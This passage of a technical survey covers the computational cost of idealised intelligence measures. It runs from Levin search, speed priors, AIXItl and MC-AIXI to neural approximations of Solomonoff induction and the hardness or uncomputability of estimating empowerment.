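The idea of penalizing programs for their running time comes from Levin's 1973 paper, which also contained his version of Cook's theorem. Levin's search applies to problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check, such as 3-SAT. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the total time, and checks whatever the programs print. If some program of l bits finds a solution in T steps, the search finds one after about 2^l × T steps.

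Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program of l ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps, and the first k phases take 2ᵏ⁺¹(k − 1) + 2 steps in total. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, after at most 62 billion steps, or about a minute on the same computer. A 40-bit program that needs the same number of steps finishes in phase 50, after three and a half years.

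The factor 2ˡ depends on the program and doesn't grow with the problem. If P = NP, Levin's search therefore already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, though possibly with an impractically large constant. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* considers how learning could reduce this factor. If a piece of code often appears in successful past programs, we can give it a short name, which shortens every program that uses it. Shortening a program by 20 bits makes the search for it about a million times faster.

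### Speed priors

In Levin's search, each extra bit of length delays a program by one phase, and so does each doubling of its running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* of 2002 turns this cost into a probability. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that is closer to Solomonoff's M:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\text{ prints }\,x}\frac{2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}}{\mathrm{time}(p,x)}$$

Schmidhuber's own prior, S_Fast, is within a constant factor of the same sum with 2^(−2·length) in the numerator, so it penalizes length more heavily.

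Suppose a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program both fit the data so far. The 3-bit program takes 16 steps and prints 0 next, while the 5-bit program takes two steps and prints 1. M gives 0 four times the weight of 1. S_Kt gives 0 a weight of 1/128 and 1 a weight of 1/64, so 1 is twice as likely. With Schmidhuber's heavier penalty on length, the weights are 1/1,024 for 0 and 1/2,048 for 1, so 0 is twice as likely.

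Both priors can learn any sequence that a program generates in polynomial time, with a number of errors that grows only logarithmically. For S_Kt, the number of errors is at most

$$2\ln 2\,\bigl(\mathrm{length}(p)+\log_2 \mathrm{time}(p,x)\bigr)$$

for any program p that prints the sequence. If a 100-bit program prints a million bits in a trillion steps, S_Kt predicts at most about 194 of them wrongly. M's error bound, by contrast, doesn't grow with the length of the sequence at all, and it covers every computable source.

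The table gives the results of Filan and colleagues. A "polynomial-time source" is a source of random data whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a polynomial-time sequence without randomness | Order of log n | Order of log n |
| Extra loss on a polynomial-time source | No useful bound known | At most the order of √(n log n) |
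| Time to approximate the prior of any n-bit string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| The same along a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

The running times differ because of long programs. After k phases of the search, the programs not yet counted can add at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast, but up to 2/(k + 1) to S_Kt. Suppose the prior of a string is 1/1,000 and we want to compute it to within 10 per cent. For S_Fast, 14 phases, or about 426,000 steps, are enough. For S_Kt, the same method needs 20,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. These are upper bounds, and a better method may exist.

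However, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate S_Kt to within a fixed percentage on every string. This is one of the few intractability results here that needs no assumption such as P ≠ NP. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's diagonal argument. If such an algorithm existed, a predictor based on it could be used to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that contradicts each of its predictions. The predictor should make few errors on that sequence because it can be generated so quickly, but it is wrong every time.

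Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time predictor can learn all sources that stay within two limits fixed in advance. The source must run within a chosen polynomial time, and its description length must grow at most logarithmically with the data. The predictor may fail on a source whose running time needs a slightly larger polynomial, whereas S_Kt covers all polynomials at once.

### AIXItl

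Hutter's work of 2000 also contained a time-limited version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Because a program could output an arbitrarily high estimate, AIXItl first searches through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. It then runs all the remaining programs in every cycle and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

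Each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps, and the initial search takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. If t is a millisecond of computing and l is 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, AIXItl needs about 12 days to choose one action. With l = 100, each action takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

AIXItl still has a guarantee that no other agent within the same limits can be shown, by a proof of the permitted length, to achieve a higher value. The guarantee doesn't cover an excellent program whose value has no proof that short. AIXItl itself needs far more than t steps per cycle, so it falls outside the class of agents it is compared with.

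### Prediction and one-way functions

The diagonal argument shows that no fast predictor works for all fast sources, but it uses a sequence built to defeat one particular predictor. A designer may care more about data that wasn't chosen with the predictor in mind. Whether such data can be hard to predict depends on whether one-way functions exist, and much of cryptography relies on their existence.

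A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but if we choose an input at random and reveal only the output, every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives that output. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some inputs are hard, and those might almost never be chosen.

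If one-way functions exist, we can use them to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator and its 256-bit seed form a 1,256-bit program that prints a million bits in a billion steps. S_Kt would make at most about 1,800 errors predicting this string, but if the generator is secure, any predictor fast enough to run would make about 500,000. In theory, even S_Fast needs only polynomial time to predict any one such string, but the bound on that time includes a factor of 2 to the power of twice the program's length, here 2²⁵¹².

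Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved a converse in 1990. If no one-way functions exist, a fast algorithm can predict data from any source that a polynomial-time program can sample, nearly as well as someone who knows the source. The algorithm inverts the function that takes a random program, runs it for a limited time and returns its output. Given the observed data, this yields a random program that would have printed them, and the algorithm runs that program further to predict what comes next. This is Solomonoff's method with a time limit. It works on average over data from the source, but may fail on a small fraction of them.

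The time-limited complexity Kᵗ is equally closely connected to cryptography. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is *mildly hard on average*. Mild hardness on average means that, for some polynomial p, every randomized polynomial-time algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) specifies that the inputs are uniformly random and that the condition must hold at all sufficiently large lengths.

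Mild hardness is a weak requirement. If p(n) = n², Kᵗ can be mildly hard even if an algorithm computes it correctly for all but one in a million strings of 1,000 bits. The theorem also concerns exact values. Most strings can't be compressed much, so guessing that Kᵗ is about n is nearly right for most of them, whether or not one-way functions exist.

Later results connect this average-case condition to worst-case ones. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts Shuichi Hirahara's theorem that, if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist if and only if approximating a version of Kolmogorov complexity for distributions is NP-hard under randomized reductions. Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima showed in 2023 that, if one-way functions don't exist, learning algorithms based on Impagliazzo and Levin's method can work on unknown and changing sources. Their running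 time grows exponentially with the data's *computational depth*, which is roughly the number of bits that a time limit adds to the shortest description. Fast sources rarely produce deep strings, so the algorithms are fast on typical data and slow in the worst case.

With unlimited computation, describing two strings together takes about as many bits as describing the first and then the second given the first. A time limit can also break this rule. Suppose the first string is a number N, the product of two random 500-bit primes, and the second string is the two primes. With unlimited time, N takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and the primes then take almost no extra bits. If factoring is hard, a fast program can't get the primes from N and needs roughly another 500 bits, although describing the primes first and then multiplying them takes only 1,000 bits in total. For the same reason, a predictor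 with a time limit would have difficulty predicting the primes after seeing N.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP. A one-way function only has to take longer than polynomial time to invert, so its existence doesn't require 3-SAT to take exponential time. Until someone finds a fast way to invert every candidate, a designer has good reason to expect that no fast predictor works for all fast sources, and to choose a narrower class of sources.

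### MC-AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI, the first working agent derived from AIXI, which replaces AIXI's program class, prior and planner. MC-AIXI considers *prediction suffix trees* instead of all programs. Such a tree assigns a probability to the next bit using the last few bits of the history, as many as it needs. The prior gives a tree with a code of c bits the weight 2^(−c), which preserves the preference for simplicity.

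There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and each further level roughly squares the number. MC-AIXI used a depth of 96 in most of its tests. An algorithm called *context-tree weighting* computes the exact mixture of all these trees without listing them. It stores one large tree and counts the zeros and ones that have followed each context. At each node, it averages two equally weighted predictions, one from treating the node as the end of a tree and one from looking further back. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the work grows with the depth, not the number of trees.

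MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures. It spends more samples on actions that have looked good so far, but still tries the others occasionally. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent has four actions and receives one of 65,536 possible observations at each step. An exact search four steps ahead would have to consider about 5 × 10²¹ futures, without counting the rewards. While learning the game, MC-AIXI sampled 500 futures for each decision.

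MC-AIXI started without the rules of any of its nine test problems, which included small mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simplified poker game. Veness and colleagues report that it matched or beat two earlier general learning agents in their comparison. However, it didn't explore as AIXI would, because planning four steps ahead is rarely enough to show that new information would be useful. It therefore also took random actions, and in Pac-Man it still did so more than a third of the time after 100,000 cycles.

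Some of AIXI's guarantees survive for a much smaller class of environments, where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles and the rule never changes. If the trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically, whereas AIXI's total stays bounded in every computable environment. If the agent can also always recover from mistakes, Veness and colleagues argue that its average reward approaches the optimum as its lifetime and the number of samples grow. They admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous. The guarantees don't apply outside this class. For example, if a light flashes once every thousand cycles and nothing else changes, a tree that uses only the last 96 bits can't learn when the next flash is due.

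### Sampling the intelligence score

In 2011 Legg and Veness included MC-AIXI in a practical test based on universal intelligence. To avoid computing the Kolmogorov complexities in Υ, they used randomly generated programs as environments, with each program of l bits generated with probability 2^(−l). An ordinary average of an agent's rewards therefore gives simple environments more weight. Legg and Veness limited the steps a program could take in each cycle and discarded programs that exceeded the limit. MC-AIXI scored higher than several standard learning agents, which scored higher than an agent that acted at random.

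If scores in such a test lie between 0 and 1, the mean score of 10,000 independently sampled programs has a standard error of at most 0.005. This covers only the error in estimating the score under the time limit. A discarded program might have defined a valid environment if it had run longer, and there is no computable bound on how much all such programs would change Υ.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

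Random programs can also supply training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated programs in a tiny programming language and ran each for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained neural networks to predict each symbol from the preceding ones. The best predictor for such data is the mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often each is generated. A network that minimized its prediction loss perfectly would therefore reproduce a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior, without searching through programs to make each prediction.

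Most random programs produce uninteresting output. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that programs can be sampled without using fair coin tosses and the mixture over them is still universal, though for a different universal machine. This holds if the sampling distribution is computable and gives every finite program text a positive probability and every infinite one probability zero. Choosing a better distribution gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

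Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted better. On data from random suffix trees, the largest Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) matched context-tree weighting, which is optimal for such data. Transformers trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training.

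As the limits on time, length and output grow, the time-limited prior converges to Solomonoff's. The network also converges to it only if it can represent the mixture and training finds it, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) has a more modest aim. If the real data come from a source in the class that supplied the random training data, the exact mixture for that class compresses them almost as well as the best member does, and the difference stays below a constant.

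### What a small training error allows

Every real network falls short of the exact mixture by some amount. Let η be its average extra loss, in bits over a whole sequence, on data drawn from the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved that the network's total squared error on a source with prior weight w is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

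Suppose η is only 0.01 bits. For a source with a complexity of 20 bits, w is about one in a million. The exact mixture's total error is at most about 14, but the bound for the network is about 11,500. For a source with a complexity of 40 bits, the network's bound is over ten billion.

The second term is unavoidable in general. If a sequence's opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, replacing the next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin tosses adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, because the opening almost never occurs in the training data. But it ruins 10,000 predictions on that sequence. Li and Teng prove that, for infinitely many sources, some predictor within the permitted η does about this badly, though they don't show that real networks fail this way.

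The extra error, averaged over sources in the same proportions as in training, is at most 0.7η, or 0.007 in the example. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail on a rare kind of task. For a family of tasks, what matters is its total share of the training data. Raising that share from one in a million to one in a hundred, while η stays the same, makes the η/w term 10,000 times smaller.

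### Proved approximations and inspired systems

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, suggest that large language models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. Any good predictor can be used as a compressor, and they cite an experiment in which Chinchilla, a language model trained on text, compressed images to 48 per cent of their original size and speech to 21 per cent. The specialized formats did worse, with PNG compressing the images to 62 per cent and FLAC the speech to 30 per cent. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each and so takes up 140 gigabytes, compared with one gigabyte of test data.

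*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) correctly objects that strong compression doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length, because any sufficiently general predictor exploits visible regularities. Genewein and colleagues also report that large language models systematically violate a condition that exact Bayesian predictors must satisfy on data whose order doesn't matter. They reply that the theory describes perfectly trained models and that real ones only come close. In that case, the theory supports a claim about a real model only if someone can say how close that model comes to perfect training.

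*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) designs training objectives for Transformers with proved bounds on compression, by relating the network's weights to programs for a Turing machine. The bounds are asymptotic, and a training method must still find the objective's minimum. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses the ideal compressor only as inspiration, and tries to approximate it with a neural network for visual puzzles. The network's results on the puzzles are evidence about its design, but the theorems about M do not apply to it.

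We would have to bound η before we could call a trained network an approximation with a known error. A test measures the network's loss, which is the exact mixture's loss plus η, so it can bound η only if we know how low the mixture's loss is. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their networks with an upper limit on the mixture's loss, calculated from shortened versions of the programs that had generated the data. All the networks beat this limit, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from an upper limit how far their losses still are above the mixture's.

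For simpler sources, an exact algorithm can compute the optimal loss. Genewein and colleagues describe networks trained on tosses of a coin whose bias changes at unknown times. The networks came within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the optimal loss on sequences of 256 symbols. Even this gap is too large to guarantee anything about rare cases. For a family of sources that makes up one millionth of the training data, Li and Teng's bound allows an average extra squared error of more than 10,000, although even the worst possible predictor can't accumulate more than 512 over 256 symbols.

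## 2005 to 2026: empowerment, whose grade depends on how the world is described

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 for an agent that performs a fixed number of actions in a small world. Its definition contains neither the sum over all programs nor the Kolmogorov complexity that make universal intelligence so hard to compute. In that setting, a program can compute empowerment to any precision. How long this takes depends on how the designer describes the world and whether the agent can react to what it sees along the way. If the number of actions has no limit and the world has a hidden memory, no algorithm can compute the agent's long-run empowerment in every case.

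### From a table of outcomes

Suppose the designer has a table that gives the probability of every sensor reading for every sequence of actions. The mutual information that empowerment maximizes is a concave function of the agent's distribution over those sequences, so a search that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. In 1972 Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published an algorithm that finds the maximum. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use it to compute empowerment. It starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and repeats three steps:

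1. For each sequence a, compute how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome, where p(s) is the current overall probability of reading s:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

2. Multiply the probability of each sequence a by 2 to the power of d(a).
3. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

The true empowerment always lies between the average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, and the largest d(a), so the algorithm can stop once these two numbers are close enough. Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate hardly changes from one round to the next, which is simpler but doesn't bound the error. For N sequences, the error after k rounds is at most log₂(N)/k bits, so with 3,125 sequences about 1,200 rounds are always enough for a precision of 0.01 bits.

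In the hallway with four actions and three rooms, d is 2 for north and east, which lead to separate rooms, and 1 for south and west, which both lead to the cellar. Empowerment is therefore between 1.5 and 2 bits. One round changes the probabilities to 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Every d(a) is then log₂ 3, so the two bounds are equal and the algorithm is finished. One round is enough in any deterministic world, because it makes all reachable readings equally likely.

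Skipping the maximization and keeping the equal probabilities is quicker, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment. Jung and colleagues show this in a world with three states, one of them inescapable. From the second state, the agent can always bring about two distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon they tried. With equal probabilities, the mutual information drops to 0.19 bits at five steps, because most of the 32 sequences end in the inescapable state. A longer horizon can also lower empowerment itself. From the first state, it falls from 1.12 bits at two steps to 1.01 at five.

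They also computed the three-step empowerment of a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi has six actions, so there are only 216 three-step sequences. Empowerment was lower in the corners than in the centre. It rose near a waiting passenger, even though the program had not been given the goal of picking up passengers, because picking one up gave the taxi another way to affect its world.

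The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the horizon.

### From a table of states

Many action sequences may lead to the same place. Suppose the world is an open grid and the agent has five actions, which are to move in one of four directions or stay put. After twenty steps the agent can be in any of 841 squares. A program can find these squares by listing those reachable so far and extending the list one step at a time, which takes fewer than 100,000 operations. The empowerment is log₂ 841, or about 9.7 bits. The number of action sequences therefore doesn't prove that empowerment is hard to compute, and in a deterministic world with a table of states it is easy.

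Chance makes empowerment harder to compute, at least in its original version. That version is *open-loop*, so the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that this greatly simplifies the theory, because each sequence counts as a single action. A *closed-loop* agent can choose each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones.

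The two versions can give different values. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a switch turns a lamp on or off, and the final sensor reading shows only the lamp. An agent that must choose before the toss cannot influence the reading, so its empowerment is zero, while an agent that sees the coin first can turn the lamp on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Open-loop empowerment in a world with chance is NP-hard to estimate, even from a table of states. Take the earlier world, where in each of 5,000 rounds the agent sets the variables of a 3-SAT formula and the world tests one random clause. If the agent passes every test, let its next ten actions each set one bit of the final sensor reading. Otherwise the sensor shows only "failed". If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can repeat a satisfying assignment, and its empowerment is at least 10 bits. If it isn't, the chance of passing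 every test is at most about 0.002, so the empowerment is less than 0.05 bits. A fast algorithm that estimated empowerment to within 4 bits would therefore solve 3-SAT.

A closed-loop agent that could see each clause before setting the variables would always pass, whether or not the formula was satisfiable. But it has far more plans to choose from than an open-loop agent. With five actions and two possible readings after each step, there are 3,125 five-step open-loop sequences and about 5 × 10²¹ closed-loop plans.

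Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment in a way that avoids listing the plans. The agent sees every state, and their measure includes the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. For each step, it adds the information that the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already reveal. They prove that this value is never lower than open-loop empowerment. If the designer has a table of states, a program can compute it backwards, as in ordinary planning. With k steps left in state s, it is

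$$V_k(s)=\max_{p(a)}\Bigl[\,I(A;S'\mid s)+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{k-1}(s')\Bigr].$$

The first term is the information that the next action conveys about the next state S′, and the second is the average empowerment remaining afterwards. Each maximization is concave and involves only single actions. For 1,000 states and 100 steps, there are 100,000 of these small problems.

However, this version measures something different, which in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable routes rather than destinations. On the open grid, twenty steps give 46.4 bits for routes but only 9.7 bits for destinations. Most of the 46.4 bits come from different ways of reaching the same square, so a designer who wants to know where an agent could end up should hesitate to switch to this easier objective.

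### From a short description

A designer usually describes a large world by a program or a list of rules, and computing empowerment can then be intractable even if the world is deterministic. Suppose an agent sets the 200 variables of a 3-SAT formula and 100 further bits. Its sensor shows the 100 bits if the variables satisfy the formula and stays blank otherwise. A few thousand logic gates can describe this world, but a table of its outcomes would need 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

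If no assignment satisfies the formula, the sensor is always blank and the empowerment is 0. If some assignment does, the agent can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and the empowerment is at least 100 bits. An estimate within 49 bits of the true value would be at most 49 in the first case and at least 51 in the second, so it would decide satisfiability. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an estimate unless P = NP. The number 100 is arbitrary. With a million further bits instead of 100, even an estimate that was off by 499,999 bits would decide satisfiability.

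Choosing an action is as hard as computing the value. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to the room with the formula and the other to a room where it can freely set 50 bits. To go where its empowerment will be highest, it should take the first door exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Allowing a slightly worse choice doesn't make the problem easier, because the wrong door loses about 50 bits of empowerment.

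The problem becomes PSPACE-hard over a longer horizon. The reduction replaces the formula with a planning problem in which reaching a goal unlocks a panel of 100 switches, and the sensor shows only the panel. The horizon is long enough for any plan that might be needed, and the agent can wait. The agent's empowerment is then 100 bits if a plan exists and 0 if none does. The horizon may be exponentially large, but writing it in binary takes only polynomially many digits.

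In the puzzle with 30 switches, for instance, the agent needs more than a billion flips to reach the goal. If the goal unlocks the panel, the agent's empowerment over the panel is zero at every shorter horizon, then climbs to 100 bits over the next hundred steps. A program that looks a million steps ahead would find no difference between this world and one where the panel never unlocks.

Polynomial memory is also enough for deterministic worlds. A program can go through every possible sensor reading, check whether some action sequence of the right length produces it, and count the readings that pass. It can make each check by repeatedly halving the run, without storing the action sequence.

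These hardness results are derived from standard theorems and are not published theorems about empowerment. But computer-security researchers have proved very similar results about quantitative information flow, the number of bits that a program's output reveals about a secret input. If we replace the secret with the agent's actions and the output with its sensor reading, the largest possible leak is the agent's empowerment. Hirotoshi Yasuoka and Tachio Terauchi proved in 2010 that, even for programs without loops, deciding whether a leak stays below a given limit is at least as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a Boolean formula. This holds for channel capacity, which is the largest possible leak, and for several other measures. In 2014 Rohit Chadha, Dileep Kini and Mahesh Viswanathan proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for programs with loops and Boolean variables.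 They measured the leak by mutual information for a fixed distribution of the secret, whereas empowerment maximizes over that distribution.

Counting methods from the 1980s can estimate deterministic empowerment over short horizons. A program adds random conditions to the sensor reading, such as "an even number of these 40 bits must be 1". Each condition rules out about half of the remaining readings. After adding each one, the program uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any action sequence still produces an allowed reading. If none does for the first time after about 60 conditions, the empowerment is about 60 bits, probably to within a few bits. The method is practical only for worlds whose formulas the solver can handle.

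The world with the formula also shows a weakness in empowerment as a measure of power. Salge and colleagues note that an agent has less empowerment if it doesn't know the state of the world. On an infinite grid, an agent with four moves has 2 bits if it knows its position and none if it doesn't. Empowerment therefore accounts for ignorance of facts, such as the code of a locked safe. But an agent facing the formula may know every fact about its world and still be unable to find a satisfying assignment in its lifetime. By definition it still has 100 bits of empowerment, which possibly no fast agent could ever use.

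### With hidden memory and no time limit

Empowerment usually refers to a fixed number of steps, and a designer may wonder what happens as that number grows. In a world with finitely many states, the last sensor reading can carry only a limited number of bits. The natural quantity is therefore the information that all the actions convey about all the readings, divided by the number of steps n:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\,\max_{p(a_1\ldots a_n)} I(A_1\ldots A_n;\,S_1\ldots S_n)$$

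Information theorists call this the capacity of a *finite-state channel*, one whose behaviour depends on a hidden state that earlier inputs may have changed. The agent's actions are the inputs and its sensor readings are the outputs. A program can compute the expression from a table for every fixed n, but this does not guarantee that a program can compute the limit.

*Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* (Elkouss and Pérez-García, 2016) proved that no algorithm can estimate the capacity of every channel with memory to within 1/5 of a bit. The result holds even for channels with 10 inputs, 2 outputs and 62 states whose probabilities are all rational numbers. A robot with ten actions and a one-bit sensor therefore has a long-run empowerment between 0 and 1 bit per step that no algorithm can estimate to within 0.2 bits in every 62-state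 world.

The proof starts from the difficulty of planning without observing the state. A *probabilistic automaton* has finitely many states, some of them marked as accepting, and each input symbol moves it to another state at random. Its value is the highest probability of ending in an accepting state that input sequences can achieve or approach. No algorithm can decide whether this value exceeds 1/2. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj widened the gap between the two cases by building a larger automaton whose value is 1 if the original value exceeds 1/2, and at most 1/2 otherwise.

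Elkouss and Pérez-García turn the larger automaton into a channel. Each of the channel's ten inputs combines one of five control symbols with a data bit. In an accepting state the channel outputs the data bit, and in any other state it outputs a random bit. One control symbol returns the automaton to its initial state and another leaves it where it is. The sender can therefore steer towards an accepting state, stay there while sending a long block of data, then reset and try again. If the steering succeeds 70 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent of the blocks get through, so the sender can transmit about 0.7 bits per step. They prove that the channel's capacity equals the automaton's value. As with the entangled games, an estimate of the capacity within 1/5 would distinguish a value of 1 from a value of 1/2 or less, and so decide an undecidable question.

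A program can still approach the capacity of these channels from below. For each n, it can find the most informative n-step plan, which an agent could repeat forever with a reset after each run. The best rate found so far never exceeds the capacity and converges to it, so this long-run empowerment is lower semicomputable, although no algorithm can guarantee an approximation to within 1/5 of a bit.

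In *Shannon Meets Turing*, Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020) proved that capacity is uncomputable even with two inputs, two outputs and two states. Their channel transmits every bit correctly in state 0 and flips it with probability ε in state 1. At each step, it changes state with probability λ. If λ is zero, the channel stays in its initial state, so the capacity is 1 if it starts in state 0 and lower if it starts in state 1. If λ is positive, however small, the channel spends half its time in each state in the long run, and its initial state doesn't affect the capacity.

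The difference between the two capacities therefore shows whether λ is zero. Boche and colleagues let λ be 2⁻ˡ if some program halts after l steps, and zero if it never halts. We can compute λ to any precision by running the program for long enough, but we may never find out whether λ is exactly zero. An algorithm that computed both capacities would eventually confirm a positive difference if the program never halts, and running the program would eventually confirm that it halts if it does. Doing both in parallel would solve the halting problem. Boche and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can approximate the capacity to within certain error margins.

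This proof requires λ to be given as a program that computes its digits, because if λ were given as a fraction, anyone could see whether it was zero. Elkouss and Pérez-García need more states but use only fractions, so their theorem is more worrying for someone who has written down an exact model. The small channel is a better warning about measured probabilities. If λ is one in a trillion and the robot takes one step per second, its world changes state about once in 32,000 years. In practice only the initial state matters, yet the long-run capacity ignores it.

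The problem remains when an agent can react to its sensor readings. In *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback*, Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues (2022) proved that capacity is uncomputable even when the sender sees every output, again with two inputs, two outputs and two states. They changed the channel so that the next state depends only on the current state, the input and the output, but otherwise the proof is much the same. Feedback can make the capacity of particular channels easier to find. When the paper was written, the capacity of the trapdoor channel, which releases one of two stored symbols at random, was known with feedback, but only upper and lower bounds were known without it.

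A designer can avoid these results by fixing the horizon or by considering only worlds in which the effect of the initial state fades. For a world with m states, Boche and colleagues give a lower estimate based on the worst initial state and an upper estimate based on the best, each with a correction of log₂(m)/n, where n is the number of steps. In worlds where the initial state's effect fades, the two estimates meet as n grows, so the problem is computable: a program can stop once they are close enough. With 62 states, the correction falls below 0.01 bits after 600 steps. But a direct calculation over those steps with ten actions would still be infeasible, because it would have to consider 10⁶⁰⁰ sequences.

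### Sampling and searching

Most practical estimators avoid listing every action sequence or every outcome. To compute empowerment for physical systems whose states vary continuously, such as a swinging pole, Jung and colleagues replaced the sum over outcomes with an average over randomly sampled outcomes. The number of operations in each round of the algorithm is then proportional to the number of samples times the square of the number of action sequences. With 3,125 sequences and 100 samples, each round takes about a billion operations.

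The resulting estimate can be too high or too low. When the agent had to learn how its world works, Jung and colleagues predicted several steps ahead by carrying forward only the average of each prediction. This tends to underestimate the noise and so overestimate how reliably different actions lead to different outcomes. They considered the error negligible for the three to five steps they used. Agents that chose actions leading to more empowered states moved to or near the states that engineers normally set as goals, such as a balanced pole.

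In a continuous world, the designer must also choose how much noise to include. If the world is deterministic, each action usually leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise, which can represent the limited resolution of sensors.

For deterministic worlds with distinct states, Salge and colleagues sample action sequences at random and count the different sensor readings. Every reading they count is reachable, so the estimate never exceeds the true empowerment. If a random sequence leads to reading s with probability p(s), then m samples find on average about

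$$\sum_s \bigl(1-(1-p(s))^m\bigr)$$

readings. With ten equally likely readings, 50 samples almost always find all ten. If one reading has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, 100 samples find fewer than seven on average. In the world with the formula, a satisfying assignment may be so rare that no feasible number of samples would find it, and the estimate would stay at zero.

Salge and colleagues used this method in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where agents rearranged the blocks to increase their empowerment. Agents with different bodies built noticeably different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agents first secured their survival and then made more of the world accessible.

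Other methods search a tree of possible futures but keep only part of it. Salge and colleagues describe one that selects the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from them. For an agent with five actions, we could keep four sequences of five steps and combine them into 256 sequences of twenty steps, instead of examining all 95 trillion possible twenty-step sequences. Restricting the agent's options cannot raise the capacity, so this too gives a lower bound, provided that the program accurately computes the capacity of the options that remain.

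### Gaussian channels

A faster approach uses a simplified model of the world. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat the agent's actions as small disturbances to what would happen if it did nothing, and assume that the effects are proportional to the disturbances. They also assume Gaussian noise and limit the total power of the actions. The channel then splits into independent directions, and a method called *water-filling* finds the best way to divide the power among them.

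Suppose there are two directions, with noise 1 and 4 relative to the agent's influence, and 5 units of power to share. The method raises both to a common level, as if pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The level is 5, so the first direction gets 4 units and the second gets 1. The capacity is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac51+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac54\approx 1.32\ \text{bits}.$$

With only 2 units, the level would be 3, and the second direction would get nothing.

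This takes polynomial time and is exact for the simplified world, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on empowerment in the real one. If a door opens only after a strong push, small disturbances don't move it, so the estimate excludes everything behind it. The approximation works better for smoothly moving bodies than for locks or formulas.

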